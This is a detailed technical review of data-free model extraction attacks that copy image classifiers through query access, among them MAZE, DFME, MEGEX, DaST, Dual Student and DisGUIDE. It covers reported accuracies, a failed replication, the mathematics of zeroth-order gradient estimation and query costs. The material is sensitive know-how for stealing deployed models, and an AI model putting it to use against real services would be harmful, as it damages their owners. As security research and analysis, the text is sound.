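These results show that the $\ell_1$ distance works better within DFME, but not that a generator needs it. MAZE uses the KL divergence, and its reported clones are about as accurate as DFME's. Replay may account for some of MAZE's success, since Kariyappa and colleagues found that it raised the clone's accuracy by 7.3% on average. Replay adds ten training steps per round, which both protect the clone from forgetting and train it more on the same answers, and either effect could explain the gain. DFME's results show that an attack can work without replay, but neither paper combined replay with the $\ell_1$ distance.

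### The reported accuracies

| Attack and victim | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE, FashionMNIST | 5 million | 91.04% | 81.9% | 0.90 |
| MAZE, SVHN | 5 million | 95.25% | 93.85% | 0.99 |
| MAZE, GTSRB | 30 million | 97.43% | 88.31% | 0.91 |
| MAZE, CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% | 0.97 |
| DFME, SVHN | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% | 0.99 |
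| DFME, CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 0.92 |
| DFME, CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 95.5% | 89.9% | 0.94 |

The MAZE figures come from the version that Kariyappa and colleagues published at CVPR in 2021. Their first version, from May 2020, gave every victim 30 million queries and reported normalized accuracies of 0.91 to 0.99, a range that other papers may still quote. The published version cut the budget for FashionMNIST and SVHN to 5 million, and the range in its abstract is 0.90 to 0.99. FashionMNIST is the victim at the lower end. (One sentence in the published discussion of the results still has 0.91.)

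The noise baseline also changed between versions. The first version sent uniform noise, in which every pixel is independent of its neighbours. The published version draws noise from an Ising model, originally a model of magnets, in which neighbouring pixels tend to match. Clones trained on this noise were much better on FashionMNIST (62.91% instead of 37.59%) and on traffic signs (38.38% instead of 18.61%), but worse on SVHN (51.86% instead of 77.68%). On CIFAR-10 they stayed at chance, with 10.17%. The generator's advantage over noise is therefore 19 percentage points on FashionMNIST, much less than in the first version, but still nearly 80 on CIFAR-10.

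Truong and colleagues write that their CIFAR-10 clone is more accurate than the one reported for MAZE, which is true only with 30 million queries and by only 0.05 percentage points (89.9% against 89.85%). MAZE's normalized accuracy is higher because its victim was less accurate. Neither comparison is clearly fairer, since a clone's accuracy depends partly on its own architecture, and normalized accuracy favors attacks on weak victims. MAZE's clone also has slightly more layers than its victim, while DFME's has far fewer. The two results are too close, and the experiments too different, to rank the attacks on CIFAR-10.

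On SVHN, DFME used 2 million queries to reach the same normalized accuracy that MAZE reached with 5 million. These figures are the limits the researchers set, not the fewest queries each attack needed, so the difference may partly reflect their choice of limits.

### The failed replication of MAZE

Truong and colleagues also tried to run MAZE. By their account, Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share the code, so Truong's group rebuilt the attack from the paper's description. On SVHN, their version reached 91.1% accuracy, close to the 93.85% reported for MAZE with two and a half times as many queries. On CIFAR-10, their best clone reached 45.6%, compared with the reported 89.85%.

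The two CIFAR-10 experiments differed, however. Truong and colleagues give their result as 0.48 of the victim's accuracy, which matches their own 95.5% victim (45.6 / 95.5 = 0.48) but not MAZE's 92.26% victim, for which the ratio would be 0.49. They therefore seem to have attacked their 34-layer network, not the 20-layer network that Kariyappa and colleagues used. They also list the result under a budget of 20 million queries, a third less than MAZE had.

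Neither difference looks large enough to halve the accuracy. DFME copied the same 34-layer victim to 88.1% with the same budget, so the victim can be copied. The KL divergence can't be the main cause, since the KL version of DFME reached 76.7% under these conditions. The number of altered copies is also an unlikely cause, because DFME reached a comparable accuracy with ten. The generator's training is a more likely one. Truong and colleagues name the optimizer, along with the loss, as a key difference between the attacks. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.0001, the generator takes steps in proportion to its gradients, so if the KL gradient fades, as Truong and colleagues argue, the generator may have nearly stopped learning. That learning rate worked against a 20-layer victim, but it may not work against this one.

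The groups also disagree about how many altered copies of each image the gradient estimate needs. Kariyappa and colleagues reported that their clone could not learn CIFAR-10 with one copy per image, whereas DFME succeeds with one. Both results fit the view that each attack works only with its own combination of settings.

The replication is fair evidence that competent researchers could not reproduce MAZE's main result on a new victim from the paper alone. It is much weaker evidence that the 89.85% figure is wrong, because nobody outside the original group had run the original code against the original victim. Kariyappa and colleagues have since published their code, linked from an October 2022 revision of their paper, so others can now test the figure directly.

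### Later runs of DFME

DFME's code was public from the start, and other groups have run it. Miura and colleagues at NTT compared DFME with *MEGEX*, their own attack on services that explain each answer by showing how strongly every pixel influenced it. They built on the public code, kept DFME's networks and settings, and trained five clones for each version of the attack. On CIFAR-10, with 20 million queries, they report 80.6% clone accuracy for DFME with the $\ell_1$ distance, 7.5 percentage points below the published figure.

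Even the 80.6% figure leaves out the worst runs. In a few trials the clone learned nothing, so Miura and colleagues stopped and repeated any trial in which its accuracy was still below 40% after 10 million queries. A real attacker would already have used those 10 million queries, and could not have measured the clone's accuracy without test images.

The 7.5-point shortfall is also a reason for caution about the comparison of losses, because it is about two thirds as large as the 11.4 points by which the $\ell_1$ distance beat the KL divergence on CIFAR-10. The choice of loss probably matters, since the gap on SVHN is nearly as large, but the exact size of its effect on CIFAR-10 is uncertain.

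*Effect of parameter tuning on reducing the number of queries* (Van Veen, 2022), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, suggests that the outcome depends heavily on settings and luck. Van Veen ran a slightly modified DFME against an MNIST digit classifier with 99.55% accuracy. He varied ordinary settings, such as the two learning rates and when they drop. The clone reached 95% accuracy after 15,000 queries with some settings but needed more than 125,000 with others.

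Repeating an attack with identical settings also gave different results. With one combination, the clone needed between 7 and 21 epochs to reach 95%, so the slowest run used three times as many queries as the fastest. Van Veen attributes the spread to the generator's random inputs. MNIST is a very easy dataset, and the thesis doesn't show that the spread is equally wide on CIFAR-10, but the failed trials at NTT also suggest that results vary between runs.

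Tuning also uses queries. Van Veen's grid search for MNIST covered 48 combinations of settings. Even if each had needed only 15,000 queries, the search would have used 720,000, more than six times the roughly 110,000 that the better settings save in one attack. A researcher can tune on their own victim model, where the number of queries doesn't matter, and then attack someone else's model with the same settings. The failed replication of MAZE suggests that this may not work.

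A clone's accuracy can also swing up and down during a single attack. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, report this problem in existing data-free attacks and suggest that constant shifts in the generated images may cause it. Without images like the victim's training data, an attacker can't tell which version of the clone is best and may stop at a poor one. Their attack, MetaDFME, trains the generator with meta-learning, a technique for finding parameters that adapt well to new tasks, so that the images shift less from round to round. In tests on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its clones were more accurate than those of the best earlier attack tested, and their accuracy was steadier.

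MAZE's replay addresses the same shift by keeping old images in the clone's training instead of slowing the generator down. Both attacks also lower the clone's learning rate as the query budget runs down, which should reduce the swings towards the end. To set that schedule, though, the attacker has to choose the total number of queries in advance.

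## Estimating the victim's gradient from its outputs

MAZE uses 69% of its queries, and DFME 29%, to estimate how the disagreement loss changes with each pixel of a generated image. The estimate is very inaccurate, and the two papers differ on how inaccurate it can be before the attack performs worse.

### Pixels instead of weights

For each image, the attacker estimates $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x$, the factor in the chain rule that depends on the victim, as 3,072 numbers. The attacker then backpropagates this estimate through the generator in place of the exact gradient, which could be computed with access to the victim's weights.

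The attacker learns less per query by altering the generator's weights than by altering the images. Suppose the attacker shifts all the weights slightly in one random direction, generates images from the same 256 random inputs with the old and new weights, and sends both sets to the victim. These 512 queries measure the slope of the loss along one direction in a space with millions of dimensions. If the attacker alters the images instead, 512 queries measure 256 slopes, one for each image, in a space with only 3,072 dimensions.

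In MAZE, as in DFME, the attacker keeps every copy valid by altering $a$, the input to the generator's final hyperbolic tangent, instead of the image $x = \tanh(a)$. There are still 3,072 values to estimate, and backpropagation through the generator starts at $a$ instead of $x$.

The choice also affects how much each pixel contributes to the generator's gradient. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent is $1 - x^2$, which is 1 for a pixel at 0 but only 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99. The same change in $a$ therefore moves the nearly saturated pixel about fifty times less, so the generator receives little gradient through it. To keep the notation simple, $x$ denotes below whichever values the attacker alters.

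### The forward-difference formula

Both attacks use the same estimate:

$$\hat{\nabla}_x \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(x + \epsilon u_i) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, $\epsilon$ is a small step, which both groups set to 0.001, and $m$ is the number of random directions. Each direction $u_i$ is a list of $d$ random numbers whose squares add up to 1, drawn so that every direction is equally likely.

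For one direction $u$, the attacker sends the image $x$ and the altered copy $x + \epsilon u$ to the victim and computes the loss for both. The difference divided by $\epsilon$ is the slope of the loss along $u$. The attacker multiplies $u$ by this slope and by $d$, and averages the results if there are several directions.

Suppose an image has two pixels and a loss of 5, and the loss rises by 3 per unit of the first pixel and by 1 per unit of the second. The true gradient is then (3, 1). The attacker doesn't know this and draws the direction (0.6, 0.8). Moving the image 0.001 in that direction raises the loss to 5.0026, so the slope is 0.0026 / 0.001 = 2.6, and the estimate is 2 × 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16). The first number is close to the true value of 3, but the second is about four times the true value of 1.

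Now suppose the attacker also draws (0.8, −0.6). The slope along it is 1.8, and the estimate is (2.88, −2.16). The average of the two estimates is exactly the gradient, (3, 1), because the two directions are perpendicular and the image has only two pixels.

The formula is also right on average when the directions are random. For a small step, the slope along $u$ is $g \cdot u$, where $g$ is the true gradient, so one estimate equals $d\,(g \cdot u)\,u = d\,uu^\top g$, and its average is $d\,\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]\,g$. The average of $u_i u_j$ for two different pixels is zero, because $u_i$ is as often positive as negative whatever $u_j$ is. The average of $u_i^2$ is the same for every pixel, and the squares add up to 1, so each average is $1/d$. Therefore $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]$ is the identity matrix divided by $d$, and the average estimate is exactly $g$.

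Researchers study such estimates in zeroth-order optimization, which optimizes a function using only its values. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, give the same short proof for directions of length $\sqrt{d}$, a length that makes the factor $d$ unnecessary.

With a finite step, the average differs slightly from the true gradient. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, explain that it equals the gradient of a smoothed function, in which each value is an average over a small neighbourhood. A smaller step reduces this bias, but they warn that if the step is too small, noise in the system may hide the difference between the two values.

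That warning matters for a real service. With the published settings, a typical entry of $u$ is about 0.018, so a step of 0.001 changes a typical pixel by at most about 0.00002. An ordinary image file stores each pixel as one of 256 levels, 0.0078 apart on a scale from −1 to 1. Rounding to these levels would erase almost all of the alteration, so an attacker has to send unrounded pixel values or take a step hundreds of times longer. The victim's probabilities must be precise too. If the gradient has length 1, the loss typically changes by about 0.00001 between the image and its altered copy, and a service could hide this change by rounding its probabilities to four decimals.

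The formula estimates the slope of the whole loss, even though the attacker could compute the clone's contribution exactly. Estimating the whole slope helps late in the attack, when the clone resembles the victim and their gradients largely cancel in the loss, leaving a small remainder. The estimation error grows with the size of the gradient, so estimating this remainder introduces less error than estimating the victim's full gradient would.

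### How close one direction comes to the gradient

An estimate from one direction $u$ always lies along $u$, so its quality depends on the angle between $u$ and $g$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random $u$ is almost always nearly perpendicular to $g$, so the cosine of this angle is close to 0.

The size of the cosine follows from a short calculation. Turn the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one, which changes nothing because all directions are equally likely. The cosine is then the absolute value of the first entry of $u$. For large $d$, its average is

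$$\mathbb{E}\,|u_1| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}},$$

which is 0.0144 for $d = 3{,}072$ and corresponds to an angle of 89.2 degrees.

Using ten directions improves the estimate only slightly. The directions are also nearly perpendicular to each other, so each captures a separate part of the gradient, and the squares of the parts add up. The cosine is then about $\sqrt{10/3072}$, or 0.057, and the exact average is 0.056. For $m$ directions, the cosine is close to $\sqrt{m/(d+m-1)}$. The table gives calculated values for a CIFAR-10 image, and its last column shows how much longer the estimate is than the true gradient.

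| Directions | Queries per image | Average cosine | Angle | Length relative to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.014 | 89° | 55 times |
| 10 | 11 | 0.056 | 87° | 18 times |
| 100 | 101 | 0.18 | 80° | 5.6 times |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.50 | 60° | 2 times |

An attacker can estimate the gradient almost exactly by altering one pixel value at a time. Liu and colleagues recommend this method when the number of queries reaches the number of input dimensions, because its error is lower. It takes 3,073 queries per image, or 786,688 for one generator step with 256 images. DFME's budget of 20 million queries would allow only 25 such steps, with almost none left to train the clone. Truong and colleagues rejected the method for this reason.

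A better estimate from the same number of queries needs better-chosen directions, because combining the answers more cleverly would hardly help. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021) shows that the best estimate from a given set of directions is the projection of the true gradient onto the space they span. With ten nearly perpendicular directions, the plain average already points in nearly the same direction as this projection, though its length differs.

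*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) compares the estimate with the victim's true gradient, after scaling both to the same length. DFME's error was similar on real and generated images, and larger than that of a rival method that takes its gradient from two clones. A method can have a smaller error than DFME and still be quite inaccurate, because two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.014 are 1.40 apart, and two perpendicular ones are 1.41 apart.

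### Why a weak estimate works and a flipped one fails

Although the estimate is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, it never points the wrong way, apart from errors due to the finite step. Its product with the true gradient is

$$g \cdot \hat{g} = d\,(g \cdot u)^2,$$

which is a square and so can't be negative. If $u$ happens to point downhill, the measured slope is negative, and multiplying $u$ by it turns the estimate round. On average the product equals $|g|^2$, the same as for the exact gradient. A small step along the estimate therefore raises the loss, on average, by as much as an equal multiple of the true gradient would.

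The rest of the estimate is random, and this limits how large a step the attacker can take. Let $S$ be a bound on how fast the slope of the loss can change. A step of $\eta \hat{g}$ then raises the loss by at least

$$\eta\,(g \cdot \hat{g}) - \tfrac{1}{2} S \eta^2 |\hat{g}|^2.$$

For one direction, the average of $|\hat{g}|^2$ is $d\,|g|^2$, so the average gain is at least $\eta |g|^2 - \frac{1}{2} S \eta^2 d\,|g|^2$. This bound is largest at $\eta = 1/(Sd)$, where it equals $|g|^2/(2Sd)$. With the exact gradient, the best step guarantees a gain of $|g|^2/(2S)$. Using one random direction makes the guaranteed progress per step $d = 3{,}072$ times smaller, and using $m$ directions increases it by roughly a factor of $m$. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* similarly relates the speed of convergence to the squared cosine between the estimated and true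 gradients, which averages 1/3,072 for one direction.

The formal results agree with this calculation. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, proved that such methods usually need at most $d$ times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods. He used normally distributed directions, for which the average squared length of the estimate is at most $d + 4$ times that of the true gradient. The journal version (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2015) keeps the bound on the number of steps. Duchi and colleagues found that the error after a fixed number of steps is about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than with ordinary gradient methods. Since the error in their setting shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, this also means about $d$ times as many steps. They proved that no method based on pairs of function values can do much better in the worst case.

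These discouraging results do not apply directly to DFME. Micaelli and Storkey ran 80,000 rounds with exact gradients on CIFAR-10, and 3,072 times as many would be 246 million. DFME needs only about 11,000 rounds, with one generator step in each. The networks differ, and 80,000 was not a minimum, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap.

One reason is that the proofs are about finding the lowest point of a fixed convex (bowl-shaped) function, while the generator only has to keep finding images on which the clone is wrong. It doesn't need the best such images, and its objective changes as the clone trains.

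Averaging also helps, because each generator step combines the estimates for a whole batch of images. What the estimates have in common adds up, while their random parts partly cancel. If all 256 images in a DFME batch needed the same change, the average of their estimates would have a cosine of 0.28 with the true gradient, about twenty times that of a single estimate. After twelve such batches, or 3,072 estimates, the cosine would be 0.71. Real images need different changes, so these figures are a best case. DFME's optimizer, Adam, also averages over recent steps.

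Truong and colleagues tested the importance of the sign by randomly reversing the estimate half of the time, using one direction per image. The reversed estimates had the same lengths and used the same number of queries, so the attack lost only reliable information about which way along $u$ the loss rises. On CIFAR-10, the clone's accuracy never rose above 20%, compared with 88.1% for the normal attack.

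The formula explains this failure, because $g \cdot \hat{g}$ averages to zero when the sign is random. Half of the steps raise the disagreement and the other half lower it by as much, so the generator makes no net progress. More steps don't help, because they have no shared direction that would add up. The experiment shows that the clone's progress in DFME depends on the victim's contribution to the generator's training, even though the gradient estimate is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient.

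### What each direction costs

Each round uses $B(N_G(m+1) + N_C)$ queries, where $m+1$ counts the $m$ altered copies of an image and the original, which all the directions share. A variant called the central difference compares $x + \epsilon u$ with $x - \epsilon u$ instead. Liu and colleagues report that its error is similar, but it needs $2m$ queries per image, or 20 instead of 11 for ten directions.

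The directions share one query on the original image, so using more of them slightly reduces the queries needed per direction. Going from one direction to ten multiplies the generator's queries by 5.5 and, by the calculation above, its progress per step by nearly ten. But this leaves fewer queries for the clone. With five clone steps per generator step, the clone trains on a fraction $5/(m+6)$ of the budget.

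Truong and colleagues varied the number of directions on CIFAR-10 and measured how many queries the clone needed to reach 85% accuracy. The rounds in the table are calculated for batches of 256 images.

| Directions | Queries per round | Clone's share | Rounds in 20 million queries | Queries to reach 85% | Rounds to reach 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,792 | 71% | 11,161 | 10.04 million | 5,600 |
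| 3 | 2,304 | 56% | 8,681 | 10.02 million | 4,350 |
| 5 | 2,816 | 45% | 7,102 | 16.33 million | 5,800 |
| 8 | 3,584 | 36% | 5,580 | 13.80 million | 3,850 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 31% | 4,883 | 20.00 million | 4,880 |

One or three directions needed half as many queries as ten. Using ten directions cut the number of rounds by only 13% (last column), so the clone seems to need several thousand rounds whatever the quality of the generator's gradient. The attack therefore needs fewer queries in total when each round uses fewer.

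The trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. The run with five directions needed more queries than the run with eight, which is hard to explain except by chance. The learning rate probably also affected the results for one and three directions. Truong and colleagues lower it for the last time halfway through training, which is at 10 million queries if these runs used the default budget. Clones often improve abruptly when the learning rate drops, and both runs passed 85% accuracy within 40,000 queries of that point. The run with ten directions reached 85% only as the budget ran out.

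Truong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against queries for the different settings. The curves were similar, and ten directions reached a comparable final accuracy. They suggest that a rough gradient is worth the queries it takes early in the attack, when the untrained clone gives the generator little guidance and any signal from the victim helps. The attacker can then spread the queries for these estimates over many rounds.

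### The dispute over one direction

Kariyappa and colleagues ran a similar test on four victims with 1, 5, 10 and 20 directions. At 30 million queries, the number of directions made little difference because most clones became accurate anyway. To make the effect visible, they cut the query budgets to 1.25 million for FashionMNIST and SVHN, 10 million for traffic signs and 20 million for CIFAR-10.

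On FashionMNIST and SVHN, fewer directions gave better clones. On traffic signs, cutting the number from 20 to 5 improved accuracy, but cutting it further to 1 reduced it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy improved from 20 directions to 10 and fell with fewer than 10. The researchers conclude that the best number depends on the difficulty of the task, because an easy task tolerates a poor gradient and benefits from the extra clone training.

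DFME's success with one direction on CIFAR-10 contradicts this for the hardest of the four tasks. But the conflict is narrower than Truong and colleagues suggest. They write that MAZE could not learn CIFAR-10 with so few directions, while the first version of the MAZE paper, from May 2020, describes only lower accuracy at the reduced budget.

A shortage of rounds can't explain the degradation. With one direction and batches of 128 images, MAZE can run about 22,300 rounds on 20 million queries, more than twice as many as with ten directions. The KL divergence alone doesn't explain it either, since DFME reached 76.7% accuracy with that loss and one direction.

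The optimizer may matter more. An estimate from one direction is about three times as long as one from ten. MAZE trains its generator with SGD, so the random part of each step grows by the same factor. DFME uses Adam, which removes most of this effect. DFME's larger batches also average twice as many directions. Neither group reports testing one direction with the other's optimizer or batch size, so this explanation is a guess.

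### Training with the exact gradient

Kariyappa and colleagues also measured how much the estimation error lowers clone accuracy. They repeated MAZE with access to the victim's internals, so that backpropagation gave the generator its exact gradient, and kept everything else the same. At the reduced budgets, using the exact gradient improved clone accuracy by 3.8% on average over the four victims. At 30 million queries, the difference was negligible.

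This suggests that an attacker with a large budget has little to gain from a better estimate, at least in MAZE. With ten directions, the estimated gradient has a cosine similarity of about 0.06 with the true gradient, so the experiment shows that training tolerates very inaccurate gradients. Kariyappa and colleagues instead conclude that their approximation is "reasonably accurate", which is wrong if they mean the gradient itself.

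The paper doesn't say whether the runs with exact gradients used the saved queries for extra rounds. A round without altered copies uses 128 × 6 = 768 queries instead of 2,048, so the same query budget would allow 2.7 times as many rounds. If the runs included those extra rounds, part of the 3.8% comes from the additional training rather than from estimation error.

### When the service supplies the gradient

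An attacker may not have to estimate the gradient if the service explains its predictions. Miura and colleagues name Google Cloud as a service that offers gradient-based explanations. Their attack, MEGEX, targets the simplest kind, Vanilla Gradient, which returns the derivative of each class's probability with respect to each pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this is 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 numbers per query, while DFME estimates one slope from each altered copy.

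These numbers are the missing term $\partial V/\partial x$ in the chain rule, and the attacker can compute the rest. For the $\ell_1$ distance, the attacker also needs the gradients of the recovered logits. They follow from differentiating the recovery formula:

$$\frac{\partial v_i^*}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{V_i}\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{1}{V_j}\frac{\partial V_j}{\partial x}$$

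(Miura and colleagues print a different expression for this case, which is not the derivative of the recovered logits.)

The generator step then needs one query per image, so a round uses $B(N_G + N_C)$ queries. At equal batch sizes, this is 6/7 of the queries in a DFME round and 3/8 of those in a MAZE round. On CIFAR-10, Miura and colleagues compared MEGEX with their own runs of DFME, using the $\ell_1$ loss for both.

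| Queries | MEGEX (exact gradient) | DFME (one direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 72.1% | 33.6% |
| 10 million | 90.4% | 74.5% |
| 20 million | 92.3% | 80.6% |

Most of the gap must come from MEGEX's better gradient, since the queries it saves per round can't account for it. After 10 million queries, MEGEX has completed about 6,500 rounds, and its clone is almost ten percentage points more accurate than DFME's after 11,161 rounds.

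That is a much larger benefit than Kariyappa and colleagues found. However, MEGEX's advantage at 20 million queries is only 4.2 points when compared with DFME's published accuracy of 88.1%. These results suggest that estimating the gradient reduces DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by between 4 and 12 points. The reduction also seems larger in DFME than in MAZE, which uses ten directions and experience replay.

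On SVHN, the attacks with exact and estimated gradients both reached 92.5% accuracy after 2 million queries. Both were already close to that accuracy after half a million queries, which fits the finding by Kariyappa and colleagues that attacks on easy tasks can succeed with poor gradients. The MEGEX abstract swaps the normalized accuracies for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which should be 0.97 and 0.98 respectively.

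An exact gradient didn't make the KL divergence work well either. Both attacks reached only 72.1% on CIFAR-10 with that loss. Miura and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients, although they too train the generator with Adam, which should offset much of the shrinking. Whatever the cause, the choice of loss lowered these clones' accuracy more than the estimation error did.

MEGEX ignores the explanations that the service returns during the five clone steps of each round. Earlier attacks did use explanations to train the clone, but Miura and colleagues note that these attacks needed surrogate images. An attack that used explanations to train both the generator and the clone might need even fewer queries.

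The attack needs a service that returns the raw derivatives for all classes. An attacker who received them only for the predicted class would have one of the ten gradients required. Miura and colleagues also did not test the more refined methods SmoothGrad, which reduces the noise in the gradient map, and Integrated Gradients, which corrects for important pixels that happen to have small gradients. Neither returns the plain derivative, so the attacker's gradient would again be an approximation, though probably a far better one than a single random direction gives.

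## Attacks that train the generator without the victim's gradient

An attacker can train the generator using only gradients from clones instead of estimating the victim's gradient. Backpropagation computes a clone's gradient exactly and without querying the victim, which leaves the whole query budget for training the clones. The difficulty is finding an objective that depends only on the attacker's own networks and still leads to images worth sending to the victim.

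Truong and colleagues' test with randomly reversed signs doesn't rule this out, because the reversal also destroyed the clone's share of the gradient.

### One clone and a requested class

In *DaST*, which appeared shortly before MAZE, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a generator with the clone's gradient alone. They wanted a clone for crafting adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. An example that fools the clone often fools the victim too.

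In each round the generator makes a batch of images, the victim answers each one once, and the attacker uses the same answers to update both networks. The clone's loss $d$ depends on the type of answer. For soft labels it is the distance between the two lists of probabilities, and for hard labels it is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the clone gives to the victim's class. The generator minimizes

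$$\mathcal{L}_G = e^{-d(V, C)} + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(C(G(z,n)),\, n\big),$$

where $n$ is a class drawn at random and $\alpha = 0.2$.

The first term shrinks as the clone's output moves away from the victim's. Without the victim's internals, this term's gradient can reach the image only through the clone. The generator therefore learns to move the clone's output away from the victim's output on the old image. But the victim's output on the new image may have moved the same way, leaving the two networks no further apart than before. This is probably why Fang and colleagues found the teacher's gradient indispensable early in training.

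The second term, the label-control loss, spreads the generated images over the classes. The generator has a separate set of input layers for each class, followed by shared output layers, and the loss is lower when the clone assigns an image to the requested class. The victim's classification would be a better training signal, but using it would require the victim's gradient. Zhou and colleagues use the clone's classification instead because the clone's outputs should approach the victim's during training. Most of the later attacks also substitute the clone for the victim in this way.

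Against a 16-layer CIFAR-10 victim, the clone reached only 25.15% accuracy with soft labels and 20.35% with hard labels, so it was nearly useless as a classifier, but it could still be used to fool the victim. One standard method of crafting adversarial examples succeeded 59.71% of the time with the soft-label clone and 59.18% with a network trained on the real CIFAR-10 images, although the changes to the images were slightly larger with the clone (1.18 against 1.01 on average). The 20 million queries that papers cite for DaST come from its test on a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft Azure, and the DaST paper gives no query count for CIFAR-10.

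### Two clones that disagree

*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (Beetham et al., 2023) replaces the victim in the generator's objective with a second clone. The attacker starts two clones from different random parameters and trains both on the same images and the same answers. The generator then searches for images on which the clones' outputs lie far apart:

$$\max_G \; \|C_1(G(z)) - C_2(G(z))\|_1$$

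The attacker owns both networks, so this step takes no queries.

Disagreement between clones is useful because they are both trying to copy the same victim. The difference between them can be written as $C_1 - C_2 = (C_1 - V) + (V - C_2)$, and by the triangle inequality the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths:

$$\|C_1 - C_2\|_1 \le \|C_1 - V\|_1 + \|C_2 - V\|_1$$

Call the left side $\delta$. The right side is at least $\delta$, so at least one clone differs from the victim by $\delta/2$ or more. The attacker knows this before sending the image to the victim.

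Suppose one clone gives an image the logits 2, 0 and −2 for dog, cat and truck, and the other gives 0, 2 and −2. Their logits differ by a total of 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, so at least one clone differs from the victim by 2 or more. If the victim's logits are 1, 1 and −2, each clone is off by exactly 2. If the victim's logits match the first clone's, the second is off by 4.

The bound doesn't rule out large errors when the clones agree. When both clones give 0, 2 and −2 and the victim gives 2, 0 and −2, each clone is off by 4 but $\delta$ is zero, so the generator gets no reward for producing that image. Two networks trained on the same data may well share such errors. The paper also claims that raising the disagreement ensures that one of the clones is moving further from the victim. This doesn't follow, because a larger disagreement raises only the lower bound on the error. For example, the generator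 could move from an image on which each clone is off by 3 and they differ by 1 to an image on which each is off by 2 and they differ by 4.

### How good the two-clone gradient is

In the paper's experiments, the two-clone gradient was closer to the victim's true gradient than DFME's estimate was, on both generated and real images and with both soft and hard labels.

This measurement probably favours the two-clone gradient, because it is made one image at a time. Much of the random error in DFME's estimate cancels over a batch and over many steps. But the two-clone gradient is wrong wherever the second clone differs from the victim, and averaging doesn't remove errors that repeat. A method can therefore be more accurate on each image without guiding the generator better over thousands of rounds.

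A round without the gradient estimate takes 1,280 queries, so a budget of 20 million lasts for 15,625 rounds instead of DFME's 11,161. However, the attacker needs more computation to train two clones.

The table gives the number of queries each attack needed on CIFAR-10 with soft labels, which the researchers read from their training curves. The rounds are calculated from the queries.

| Accuracy reached | DFME, queries | Dual Student, queries | DFME, rounds | Dual Student, rounds |
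|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.89 million | 3.57 million | 2,730 | 2,790 |
| 80% | 7.02 million | 5.54 million | 3,920 | 4,330 |
| 85% | 11.56 million | 6.43 million | 6,450 | 5,020 |

Dual Student and DFME need about the same number of rounds to reach accuracies up to 80%. In this range, Dual Student saves queries only because it uses fewer per round, and its gradient doesn't speed up learning. It also needs fewer rounds to reach 85%, but part of that difference may come from the learning-rate schedule. DFME lowers the learning rate at 6 million and 10 million queries, and if Dual Student kept that schedule, each attack passed 85% soon after one of these drops.

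After 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, Dual Student reached 91.34% accuracy, compared with the 88.10% that Truong and colleagues had published for DFME. The lead was larger on FashionMNIST with 2 million queries, 91.17% against 85.17%, but only 0.4 points on SVHN. Dual Student's scores come from averaging the outputs of its two clones, whereas DFME has one clone. Averaging two separately initialized networks usually raises accuracy by itself, so some of the lead would remain even if Dual Student's queries were no better than DFME's.

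Generator steps no longer use queries, so the attacker could take more of them, but this didn't help. Accuracy stayed near 91% with four to six clone steps per generator step, but fell to 66.59% with one and 76.05% with ten.

### What changes with hard labels

Hard labels make the gradient estimate much weaker. Changing an image by a step of 0.001 almost never changes the victim's most likely class, so the loss usually differs between an image and its altered copy only because the clone's output changes. The attacker then uses queries to get a noisy estimate of the clone's gradient, which backpropagation would give exactly without any queries.

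*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* adapted DFME to hard labels using two different losses. On CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, DFME reached 56.35% accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy and 68.40% with the other loss, while Dual Student reached 78.72%. The ten-point lead over the better DFME version is about three times as large as the lead with soft labels, which fits the view that gradient estimation is most wasteful with hard labels.

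Dual Student also works when the attacker doesn't know how many classes the victim has. The clones begin with the classes seen so far and gain an output whenever the victim returns a new class. This version reached 74.95%.

### Disagreement together with diversity

*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) also trains two clones on identical data and rewards the generator when they disagree. It measures disagreement with the standard deviation of the clones' probabilities for each class. With two clones, this is in effect the $\ell_1$ distance between their probabilities, because the standard deviation of two numbers is proportional to the distance between them. The formula also works for three or more clones.

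The generator's loss has a second term, which Rosenthal and colleagues took from the earlier attack DFMS. To compute it, the attacker averages the clones' probabilities over the whole batch, which gives one number $\omega_k$ per class, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \sum_k \omega_k \log \omega_k.$$

This sum is the negative of the entropy, and it is lowest when every class has the same average probability.

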